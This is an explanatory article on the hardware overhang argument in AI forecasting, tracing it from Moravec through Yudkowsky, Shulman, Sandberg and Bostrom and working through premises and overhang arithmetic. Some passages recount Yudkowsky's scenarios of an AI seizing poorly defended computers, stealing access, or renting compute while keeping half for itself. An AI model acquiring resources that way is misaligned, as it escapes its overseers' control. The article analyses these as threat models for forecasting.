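# The hardware overhang argument and software-limited AI progress

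## What the argument says and the terms it needs

The hardware overhang argument, used in AI forecasting, concerns how suddenly human-level artificial intelligence would arrive. Suppose computers powerful enough to run such an AI exist before the algorithms for it do. Computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the algorithms, so the first program that works needs only a small part of the hardware its makers already own or can rent. They can immediately use the rest to run more copies, run the program faster or build a bigger version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, among others, developed the argument between 1998 and 2014.

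If a bookkeeping program uses a tenth of an office computer, the office can run nine more copies without buying anything, and the only delay is the time it takes to start them. A program that needed the whole machine would require another computer for each further copy. The argument applies this reasoning to a program that can do a person's intellectual work, on machines with room for far more than ten copies.

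*Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for them. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, there will probably be many powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software is developed before the hardware to run it has become cheap. The first powerful AI is then very expensive, so it stays rare.

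An overhang in this sense requires enough hardware to run many systems, so hardware that can barely run one doesn't qualify, however impressive that system is. Later writers have used "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" to mean several other things, and the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that no consensus definition exists.

### Hardware, algorithms and the last thing missing

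Hardware means chips, memory and the cables between them. Algorithms, which writers on this subject often call "software", are the methods the hardware follows, including the design of an AI system and the procedure by which it learns. Each can partly substitute for the other. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) explains that a more efficient algorithm or faster hardware speeds up performance when the other is held fixed. The paper also separates the speed of an AI's performance from its level. Extra hardware may let a chess program make the same moves sooner, which is a gain in speed, or search further ahead and make better moves, which is a gain in level.

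Human-level AI needs enough affordable hardware and the right algorithms, so it arrives when researchers have both. Progress is hardware-limited if the hardware comes last and software-limited if the algorithms come last.

In the hardware-limited case, the builders of the first AI build it as soon as computers become cheap enough. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, says that the first AI should then be close to the limit of what researchers can afford, with little computing power to spare for extra copies. In the software-limited case, hardware passed the required level some time ago and kept improving. If the computing power a project can afford doubles every two years, and the algorithms come six years after the hardware was sufficient, the project has eight times the computing power it needs.

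The amount of hardware an AI system needs depends on its algorithm. An inefficient method on a large computer might match an efficient method on a modest one. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) makes this point using the human brain as the standard. It defines hardware as human-level when it can perform as many computations as a brain at no greater cost, and software as human-level when it uses hardware as efficiently as a brain does. If either is better than that, the other can be worse, and the two together may still produce human-level AI.

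How much hardware is "enough" for AI depends on the design. The relevant amount is what the first AI system to reach human-level ability across most intellectual tasks needs. An efficient first system leaves a lot of hardware over, while a wasteful one may leave none, even on computers that a better design would hardly fill.

### Amounts and rates

Measuring any of this requires two units with similar names. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a rate, as litres measure the water in a bath and litres per minute measure the flow from the tap.

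Training an AI system takes a total amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while running it takes a rate of computation, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the Nvidia H800 chip, which matches the peak of the better-known H100. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

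Real training never reaches the peak rate. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training achieves 15% to 35% of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 25%, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would do the same work in about 47 days.

### Searching, training and running

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a second AI Impacts page from 2018, lists three stages at which AI uses computation (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI). Researchers first try out possible designs and discard most of them. They then train a particular system, using a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well. Training happens once and produces a file that any suitable machine can copy. Finally, somebody runs the system, which uses hardware for as long as each copy is at work. A model's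 training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing it, and its running compute is the number of operations per second that one finished copy needs.

AI Impacts tends to think that searching takes much more computation than training, and training much more than running. If so, this difference creates spare hardware beyond what accumulates over the years of waiting. Whoever succeeds in the search would already have enough hardware to train the system quickly and then run vast numbers of copies.

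Company accounts give a rough idea of the first two stages today. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over slightly different periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than big training runs do, final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

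Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's analysis, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running its models. The $1.8 billion covered all of the company's own customers, so running a single copy of a model accounts for a tiny part of it.

The overhang factor is the hardware available to a project divided by the hardware that one copy of the first working design needs. If a project has 10^19 FLOP/s and the design needs 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, the factor is 1,000.

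"Available" compute can mean only the machines a project already has, or it can include those it might rent, buy or, in the more alarming versions of the argument, steal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s and estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. If a project with that share somehow gained the use of the whole operational supply, its overhang factor would rise seven to tenfold.

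Having 1,000 times the computing power that one copy of a system needs can help in different ways. A thousand copies could work side by side, each doing a separate job at the original speed. One copy running a thousand times faster would get through three years of thinking in a little over a day, provided that the work divides well enough among the chips. A larger version might solve problems that the original could not solve at any speed. Both Sandberg's account and the general form of the argument cover all of these uses.

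### What the argument leaves aside

People most often confuse the overhang argument with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does AI research that yields a better system, which then does better research. The overhang argument doesn't depend on this process, because the owners of the first human-level program could start ten thousand copies even if it never contributed an idea to AI research. Self-improvement also doesn't require a sudden surplus. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how ordinary improvements in AI software could feed back into further improvements, and its analysis does not depend on a discontinuous jump.

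The two processes can still reinforce each other. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard takeoff*, ranks recursive self-improvement as the biggest reason to expect a sharp break with the past, but treats extra hardware as a separate reason. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. The takeover only runs the same program on more machines, so it is not itself recursive. But every later improvement to the program then benefits all of those machines, so self-improvement may speed up dramatically. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

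*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates hardware overhang from self-improvement mathematically. One part of the model tracks how capable AI software becomes as it contributes to its own development. Another compares the computing power needed to run software of that capability, C_req, with the computing power that the physical infrastructure can support, C_phys. People can deploy the software only when C_req is no greater than C_phys. An overhang depends on what the model calls "physical headroom". When headroom is set at 8, the infrastructure stays ahead of the software. When it is set at 0.75, a hardware shortage already holds back the arrival of AGI. The shortage limits which systems people can use, but it does not directly change the strength of the self-improvement feedback at a given level of capability.

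A different argument is that cheap hardware will itself lead to AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the usual version, in which computer hardware keeps improving exponentially and processing power beyond that of the human brain becomes inexpensive within several decades. Given such power, somebody will probably develop the software within about two more decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

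The overhang argument assumes that hardware matching the brain will not be enough to produce human-level AI, at least for a while. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that such hardware had already arrived at the brain's cost, a 45% chance that it would come by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. If hardware were nearly all that mattered, human-level AI should arrive at roughly the same time as this hardware. On the overhang argument, a hardware surplus can start to build from that date.

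The argument is conditional and does not predict that AI is near. If the algorithms come last, the hardware will already exist when the first working design arrives. People who expect human-level AI next year and people who expect it in 2150 can both accept this. Those who expect it later have more reason to worry about a jump, because on Sandberg's reasoning a longer wait for the algorithms means more accumulated hardware and a sharper transition.

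### Why the size of the surplus matters

The size of the overhang matters in practice because it affects how much warning people get. If the overhang factor is about one, the first human-level AI is a single, very expensive system that does roughly the intellectual work of one person. Researchers can study it and governments can argue about it, while the number of such systems grows only as fast as people build or free up more hardware. If the factor is 100,000, the same breakthrough gives one organisation the equivalent of a large city's workforce, perhaps within days.

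Takeoff is forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the question is how long it will take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. The size of the surplus matters to the answer because it determines how much machine labour is available at the start, for AI research or anything else.

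The years before a breakthrough may offer little warning either. In Sandberg's picture of a late breakthrough, AI performs disappointingly for a long time until the right insights come together. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems docile, and the advantage of moving first would tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

AI Impacts measures this kind of suddenness by the size of a discontinuity, an advance that puts some measure of progress well ahead of its earlier trend. It expresses that size in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, computer chess made a jump of a little over five years. A large jump on the way to human-level AI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage, and for the outcome to depend on a single decision to deploy. People who expect such a jump have to prepare safeguards before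 the first system exists, while those who expect a gradual arrival can hope to learn from early systems that are weak, expensive and few.

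## How the argument was stated, 1998 to 2014

The overhang argument grew out of the older argument that cheap hardware will itself lead to AI. Shulman and Sandberg cite versions by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985), the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) and the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999). Critics replied that a fast computer doesn't come with a program for thinking. The overhang argument builds on both the falling price of computing and the critics' reply. Yudkowsky, and then Shulman and Sandberg, made it about ten years after Moravec's best-known forecast.

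### Moravec and the price of a brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision researchers had already written programs that do similar work. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to keep up. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

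Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. An ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since Moravec had no independent measurement of how much of Kasparov's brain goes into chess.

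The largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use one to build an artificial person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

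Moravec was forecasting when AI would arrive, but his prices also imply a hardware surplus. If $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing on the day AI arrives, $20 million buys 20,000 brains' worth. Any government or large company would therefore have an overhang under his forecast, even though he thought hardware was what limited AI progress. Whether hardware is the last requirement to be met depends on the size of the budget assumed.

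His evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from the field's history. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period, machines began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

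When Moravec was a student, the orthodox view was the opposite, that AI was limited by software. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. The belief that software would lag behind hardware is therefore older than the overhang argument. The computers McCarthy considered sufficient ran at about 1 MIPS. A single H800 chip has a peak rate roughly a billion times higher, and developers train one model on thousands of such chips.

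Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. By 2009 he expected computers to take another 20 to 30 years to close the gap, seemingly because he thought computing costs had been falling more slowly since 1990. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, knew of no evidence for that slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with his earlier estimates. If so, the price of computing was the part of his forecast that held up.

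In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He treated hardware and software as separate problems, and looked to methods modelled on the brain and progress in neuroscience to solve the software problem.

### "A small matter of programming"

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published in the same journal as the essay, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) raised the objection that matters most for what came later. Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the constraint there. They chose problems they considered "knowledge-limited", where progress depends on how much knowledge a program contains, so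 success in the fields Moravec cited is weak evidence about these other problems.

Moravec answered that those researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody handed a few researchers vast computing power overnight, but he thought that under existing conditions "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

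He then worked out a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so does each researcher's computer. The computers start at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and AI needs 10^8 MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings, so the researchers succeed around year 20. If the funders sack half of them and use the money to double the computing power of the rest, AI could come in year 19. If they keep only ten people and give each a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware is powerful enough in year 14. But running the AI then also costs $10 million a year, which few uses would justify.

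Moravec didn't believe in the ten-person version, because ten people couldn't do enough trial and error. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". His faster schedules therefore all hold only if fewer people can make the necessary discoveries in less time. Hanson argued that if adding workers had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. That plan is absurd only if research takes time that spending more money can't shorten, and Shulman and Sandberg later built their case on that possibility.

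Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who took part in the same exchange, came closer to describing an overhang. He guessed that one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators would fit on a $20 software-reconfigurable chip. An engineer could then add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and apply it to any problem. In that case, he argued, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, and AI was "'merely' a small matter of programming". He did not account for Deep Blue having only a thirtieth of the power that Moravec estimated for a brain. Thirty sets of chips would still have cost less than $180,000, but it was a guess that they could do other kinds of thinking as efficiently as chess.

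Sandberg, who also commented, thought Moravec's figure for the brain might be ten or a hundred times too low, and he ended by asking, "How much do algorithms matter?"

Twelve years later, Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* restated the hardware argument with looser dates. In this version, cheap processors match the brain by, for example, 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and by 2070 it has set off an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement. Sandberg found the forecast about processors pretty plausible and the intelligence explosion moderately so. He reported that critics usually attack the step from cheap processors to AI, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier did in 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2008 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010. All three argued that having amazing hardware doesn't mean anyone knows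 how to run an AI on it.

The 30-year lag is the weakest part of the argument, and the conference paper that Sandberg was summarising allows only 20 years. Price records support an estimate of when a given amount of computing will cost $1,000, but no comparable record shows how long it takes to learn what to do with a computer after getting one. The critics' objection does not dispute the price trend, but if they are right, there is no deadline, and computers go on improving while researchers remain stuck.

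### Yudkowsky's two overhangs

Yudkowsky wrote about a "hardware overhang" in 2008, during a long debate with Hanson over how suddenly AI would take off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013), where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the debate as a book with guest posts by Shulman. In his essay on hard takeoff from that debate, Yudkowsky makes two claims about hardware, only one of which depends on algorithms coming last.

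He called the first a "resource bonanza", as when the slow AI on a thousand processors takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI gaining hardware without theft, by finding a service with practically unlimited demand, renting huge amounts of computing power to supply it, and using half of that power to pay the bills while keeping the other half for itself. He contrasted the pace with evolution, which took around five million years to enlarge the brain of human ancestors fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

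More hardware helps only a program that can use it. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He allowed that even a better program might improve far less than in proportion to the added hardware.

A bonanza of this kind can happen even if the hardware wasn't ready years before the software. The AI in the example might need every machine its makers own, and they might have built it as soon as they could afford those machines. It gains because other people have far more computers than its makers do. The argument would therefore also hold in a hardware-limited world, provided that the AI can seize or rent computers that others are using.

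Yudkowsky described his other claim as "a subtler sort of hardware overhang". It concerns serial speed, the rate at which a machine can do steps that must come one after another. Processors in 2008 ran at about 2 billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that whatever the brain does in real time, it must do in fewer than 100 successive steps. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel work consists of looking up stored answers, because neurons are too slow to compute them. If so, a well-designed program on a midsize cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a person, "even if the total parallel computing power was less".

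That last condition separates Yudkowsky's claim from the usual overhang argument, which needs enough hardware for many AI systems. He was describing a cluster with less total computing power than one brain. He predicted a jump when one mind moves from the speed of neurons to the speed of chips, because "our computing hardware has run so far ahead of AI theory".

Moravec's figure shows how much this depends on the guess about stored answers. Suppose each second of human thought takes 10^14 instructions. One 2008 processor, at one instruction per cycle, would need 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, to execute them. A thousand processors sharing the work perfectly would need 50 seconds, so the cluster would think fifty times more slowly than a person. To think faster than a person, the cluster would need software that uses only a small fraction of the operations Moravec attributed to the brain.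 Yudkowsky suspected that such software was possible but did not estimate the fraction.

He also put little weight on the number of copies. He noted that a human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. Likewise, a thousand scientists who divide up a field's papers and then talk are a poor substitute for one mind that has read them all and can connect them directly. On this view, an AI with spare hardware should use it to become a bigger or faster mind, and making duplicates would be second best. Later writers emphasized duplication instead, probably because it needs no further invention.

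He also mentioned another kind of overhang in one sentence, saying that people use their existing experimental data inefficiently, so a better reasoner might learn a great deal from it. Bostrom later made a similar point about everything that people have written.

### The 2013 restatement

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the subject in more economic terms. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks what return an AI gets when it invests its thinking in better software, faster computers or more computing power, and then reinvests the proceeds. Yudkowsky repeated his comparison with a uranium pile, this time with figures from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron there led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons. About 0.6% of neutrons in such a pile are released late, by the decay of fission products, and because the reaction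 depended on these delayed neutrons, it doubled only every two minutes. With the same multiplication from immediately released neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more hardware "by buying (or stealing) access". He calls the AI "prompt critical" because existing hardware lets it reinvest without waiting for anybody to build new chip factories, just as prompt neutrons let the reaction in a nuclear pile grow without waiting for delayed neutrons. When the AI runs out of spare computing within reach, it has to be clever enough to make better hardware. Yudkowsky assumes it can then design its own molecular factories, which is a much stronger assumption than that it can rent servers.

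The report also sets out a scenario in which spare hardware adds little. If each equal step of progress took exponentially more thinking than the last, engineers might build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, run millions of copies, and find that together they accomplish only logarithmically more than one. If output grew with the base-ten logarithm of the number of copies, going from ten copies to a million would multiply it by six. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that intelligence works this way, and cites human evolution, which didn't need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in ability. But the scenario shows that the number of copies an organisation can run doesn't by itself determine how much they get done.

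### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

The version of the argument that most later writers recognise comes from "Implications of a software-limited singularity", a talk Shulman and Sandberg gave at a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010. They used "singularity" to mean the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring. Sandberg summarised the talk on his blog the next day, and there is also an eight-page paper.

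Much of the talk was about whether better hardware makes AI perform better. The speakers found only a weak link in many fields. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers use bigger datasets, and the growth of the industry had drawn clever people into computer science. But software improvements often seemed to allow bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

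Moravec could have explained the same record by a lack of computing power. If AI needs 10^8 MIPS, even an enormous hardware improvement should give disappointing results if it ends far below that level, and he estimated that home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS by 2009. The big research machines were much closer, but he thought AI programs seldom ran on them. Forty years of modest results are what one would expect from either a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power.

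In Sandberg's summary, AI requires new algorithms, and these appear hardly any faster than they used to because of serial bottlenecks, meaning work that has to happen in sequence. He gives three reasons. The necessary ideas are rare. Research effort doesn't scale with the number of people, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten, although both teams put in 10,000 years of labour. And experiments take time to design and run, while the next step has to wait for the results. Hanson's millions of researchers, hired on the day the hardware gets cheap, would run into all three problems. If the bottleneck is real, progress should be slow and intermittent, and possibly unpredictable.

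Hardware has no such bottleneck in this account and keeps improving. The billionfold gain over 40 years that Sandberg cites is a factor of nearly 180 per decade. At that pace, if the insight came ten years after a machine could first run the system, a new machine could run about 180 copies. After twenty years, it could run more than 30,000.

The next step in the argument is that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owners can give it, however they use it. This goes beyond Yudkowsky's subtler overhang, because an AI that gains nothing from running faster can still gain from having more copies.

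Software optimists should then expect an early singularity, in which the intelligence explosion at first grows "just" as fast as hardware, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg added that it looks hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth singularity.

That last remark is stronger than the reasoning behind it, because it treats the date when hardware becomes sufficient as fixed and lets only the software date vary. If chip progress stalls, or if the first AI needs a thousand times more computing than the brain estimates suggest, sufficient hardware could also arrive late, and the singularity would then be late and gradual. If Clemmensen had been right in 1998, a lucky idea the following year would have made the singularity both early and sharp. The sharpness depends on the gap between the two dates, and the date of the singularity is only a rough guide to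 that gap.

The same logic covers brain emulation, the proposal to scan a human brain in detail and run a simulation of it on a computer. An emulation needs fast hardware, good scanning and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. If the neuroscience comes last, Sandberg noted, the first successful emulation also meets an overhang. Nobody in that case has discovered a clever algorithm for thinking, so the argument doesn't depend on a flash of theoretical insight. Any slow requirement other than hardware will do. (Sandberg hoped that emulation might come early enough to be hardware-limited, and he also raised, without much confidence, the deliberate slowing of Moore's law.)

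### Copying, and Bostrom's equation

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" sums up the advantage of copying AI software as "instant intelligence; just add hardware!" A new human worker, by contrast, needs about two decades of upbringing and schooling.

In 1998, Moravec anticipated the surplus of computing power that AI Impacts later traced to the difference between what is needed to train software and what is needed to run it. He expected factories to train robots' software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own processor, then copy the result into large numbers of machines, so that each customer's copy would be "born" fully educated. By these figures, a factory could run about 1,000 robot minds on its training computer on the day training ended.

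Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to its widest readership and gave it a place in a more general scheme. The fourth chapter, on the speed of an intelligence explosion, rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people or machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Doubling optimisation power and halving recalcitrance makes the system improve four times as fast. If the AI does most of the design work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence, and if recalcitrance stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth.

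Spare hardware can affect both terms. While it lasts, recalcitrance is very low, because the owners can increase the system's total output by starting more copies, with hardly any design work. If the copies then do AI research, optimisation power rises too. Neither Yudkowsky, in describing a bonanza, nor Shulman and Sandberg, in describing a late breakthrough, separated these effects as clearly. The equation also shows why a surplus helps only once. After the copies fill the available machines, more hardware has to come from new purchases or new factories, and recalcitrance rises again.

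Bostrom gave other reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers might miss one key idea until everything else is in place, and finding it could then take a system from well below human ability to well above it. This is Sandberg's late insight, except that the jump comes from the software and requires no spare hardware. A system might also have two ways of solving problems and always use whichever works better. If the weaker one is improving quickly, observers see no change until it overtakes the other, and then performance suddenly climbs. This case mostly concerns how observers misread steady progress, and it gives little reason to think that improvement would be easy.

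Bostrom also described a content overhang, separate from the hardware one. Content here means what a system knows, as opposed to its basic design. People have spent centuries writing down their knowledge, and much of it is on the internet. If an AI reached human level without having absorbed that material, and could read very fast, it would learn a great deal in a short time even if nobody could improve its algorithms. Yudkowsky argued similarly in his sentence about unused experimental data, although he meant better inference from evidence rather than reading.

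It is hard to explain why the material in a content overhang would still be unread. A system learns to read by reading, so one that reads at a human level has probably already read much of the internet. This is roughly what has happened, since developers now train language models on a large part of the public web long before the models match people in all areas. If understanding instead arrived all at once, earlier reading would have done the system little good, but the jump would then come from the sudden gain in understanding, and the unread material would only make it larger.

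The same difficulty applies to hardware. If extra computing is cheap and improves a mediocre AI, its makers have good reason to buy it before the AI reaches human level, which leaves little surplus at the breakthrough. A small group with no money could not do this, but its first human-level system might earn or steal resources that the group never had. A government project or a large company would already have spent what it could. Bostrom's case for a large hardware overhang is therefore strongest if extra computing greatly improves the system that follows the breakthrough but does little for earlier ones.

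## The argument in five premises, with its arithmetic

Yudkowsky, Shulman, Sandberg and Bostrom told the story in different ways, but the version that ends in a sudden jump rests on five premises:

1. Hardware sufficient for human-level AI becomes affordable before anyone can write the software.
2. Hardware keeps improving during the wait, and people can divert it to AI.
3. The first working design needs much less hardware than its makers have available.
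4. No slightly weaker system has already taken up that hardware.
5. Extra hardware quickly becomes extra capability.

Premises 1 to 3 imply an overhang, meaning there is enough hardware to run many copies of the first AI as soon as it works. Adding premises 4 and 5 implies a jump in what AI can do. One can accept the overhang and still doubt the jump. AI Impacts, which defined the term, isn't convinced by any argument it has seen for a large discontinuity in AI progress.

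### What fails without each premise

If premise 1 is false, hardware arrives last, no surplus has accumulated, and the number of copies grows only as fast as people add hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online dashboard, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the hardware available for human-level AI grew at that rate, going from one copy to 64 would take about four and a half years. With an overhang of 64, the makers would only have to start the program 63 more times.

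Even if a project starts training as soon as it can afford to, it can still run many copies at once on the hardware that training frees up. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs about 10^19 FLOP/s. If a finished copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the training machines can run roughly 1,000 copies on the day training ends. So the belief that AI is hardware-limited is grounds for dismissing the argument only if running a copy also takes a large share of the hardware that trained it.

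Premise 2 claims both that chips will keep improving and that the project will be able to buy or rent them. If chips stopped improving, a project that waited fifteen years would get no more computing power for its money than at the start. If chips improved but their owners kept them busy and refused to sell or rent them, the project couldn't use the surplus. It would have to build its own data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale one takes about two years. Many copies might still appear, but not suddenly.

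If premise 3 is false, the first working design needs all the computing power its makers can get, so they can run only one AI or a few, however long hardware has been improving. Engineers would probably then reduce the computing power it needs, and the number of copies would grow over the months or years that this takes.

If premise 4 is false, the hardware is already running a system nearly as good as the new one. The new system might spread to a million machines in a week, but on each it would replace a slightly worse one, as a new audio player does in AI Impacts' comparison. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that models disagreements about AI risk, likewise treats an overhang as enlarging a jump that something else causes, not as causing one by itself.

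If premise 5 is false, the owners start their thousands of copies but get little more done than before.

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. But they aren't independent. If extra hardware makes even mediocre systems much better, premise 5 is more likely to be true but premise 4 is less likely, because, as with Bostrom's overhang, companies would have bought the hardware before the breakthrough.

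### The size of the surplus

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys. Suppose a project could afford exactly one copy's worth of hardware when the wait began, and at the end it spends the same amount on the newest chips. Then:

overhang factor = 2^(years of delay ÷ doubling time of price-performance)

If the wait lasts 15 years and price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, there are six doublings, and the factor is 64. If the project's budget also rises a hundredfold, the factor is 6,400.

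Both figures hold only if the first design is as efficient as the one forecasters assumed when they judged hardware sufficient. If it uses 50 times as much computing as necessary, the factors fall to about 1.3 and 128. A factor of 50 is a little over five and a half doublings, or 14 years at this pace, so the inefficiency cancels the gains from 14 of the 15 years of waiting.

This correction is easy to count twice. Forecasters often measure the delay from when hardware could run a program as efficient as the brain, and they need to divide by the inefficiency of the first design. But a forecaster who measures from when hardware could run that inefficient design gets a shorter delay that already includes the correction, and shouldn't divide again.

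The 2.5-year doubling time in this example matches older measurements. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work, and 2.07 years for the GPUs common in machine learning.

Epoch AI more recently estimated faster growth. It divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 by their total cost in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow about 400-fold in fifteen years. The table shows the example at both rates.

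| Assumptions, with a 15-year wait | Doubling every 2.5 years | Growth of 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget, efficient first design | 64 | 400 |
| Budget up a hundredfold, efficient first design | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| Same budget, first design 50 times less efficient | 1.3 | 8 |
| Budget up a hundredfold, first design 50 times less efficient | 128 | 800 |

The faster rate matters most in the third row. At the older rate, a wasteful first design uses up almost the whole surplus. At the newer rate, hardware improvements make up for a factor of 50 in about ten years, and the last five years of waiting leave room for eight copies.

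The 400 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 36% to 66% a year, which compounds to between 100 and 2,000 over 15 years. The growth was also uneven. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years of data that include one such jump are a weak basis for a fifteen-year projection.

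A comparison over a longer period gives some support. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is a doubling roughly every 1.7 years, although the comparison covers only two chips from one company.

The measure probably overstates the computing power a project would have. It uses the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, but real speed depends on memory, the connections between chips and the software. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to have them made, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. The formula also assumes the project buys everything at the end. A project that had spent the same amount in each of the last five years would own machines with, on average, about half the performance per dollar of the newest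 ones.

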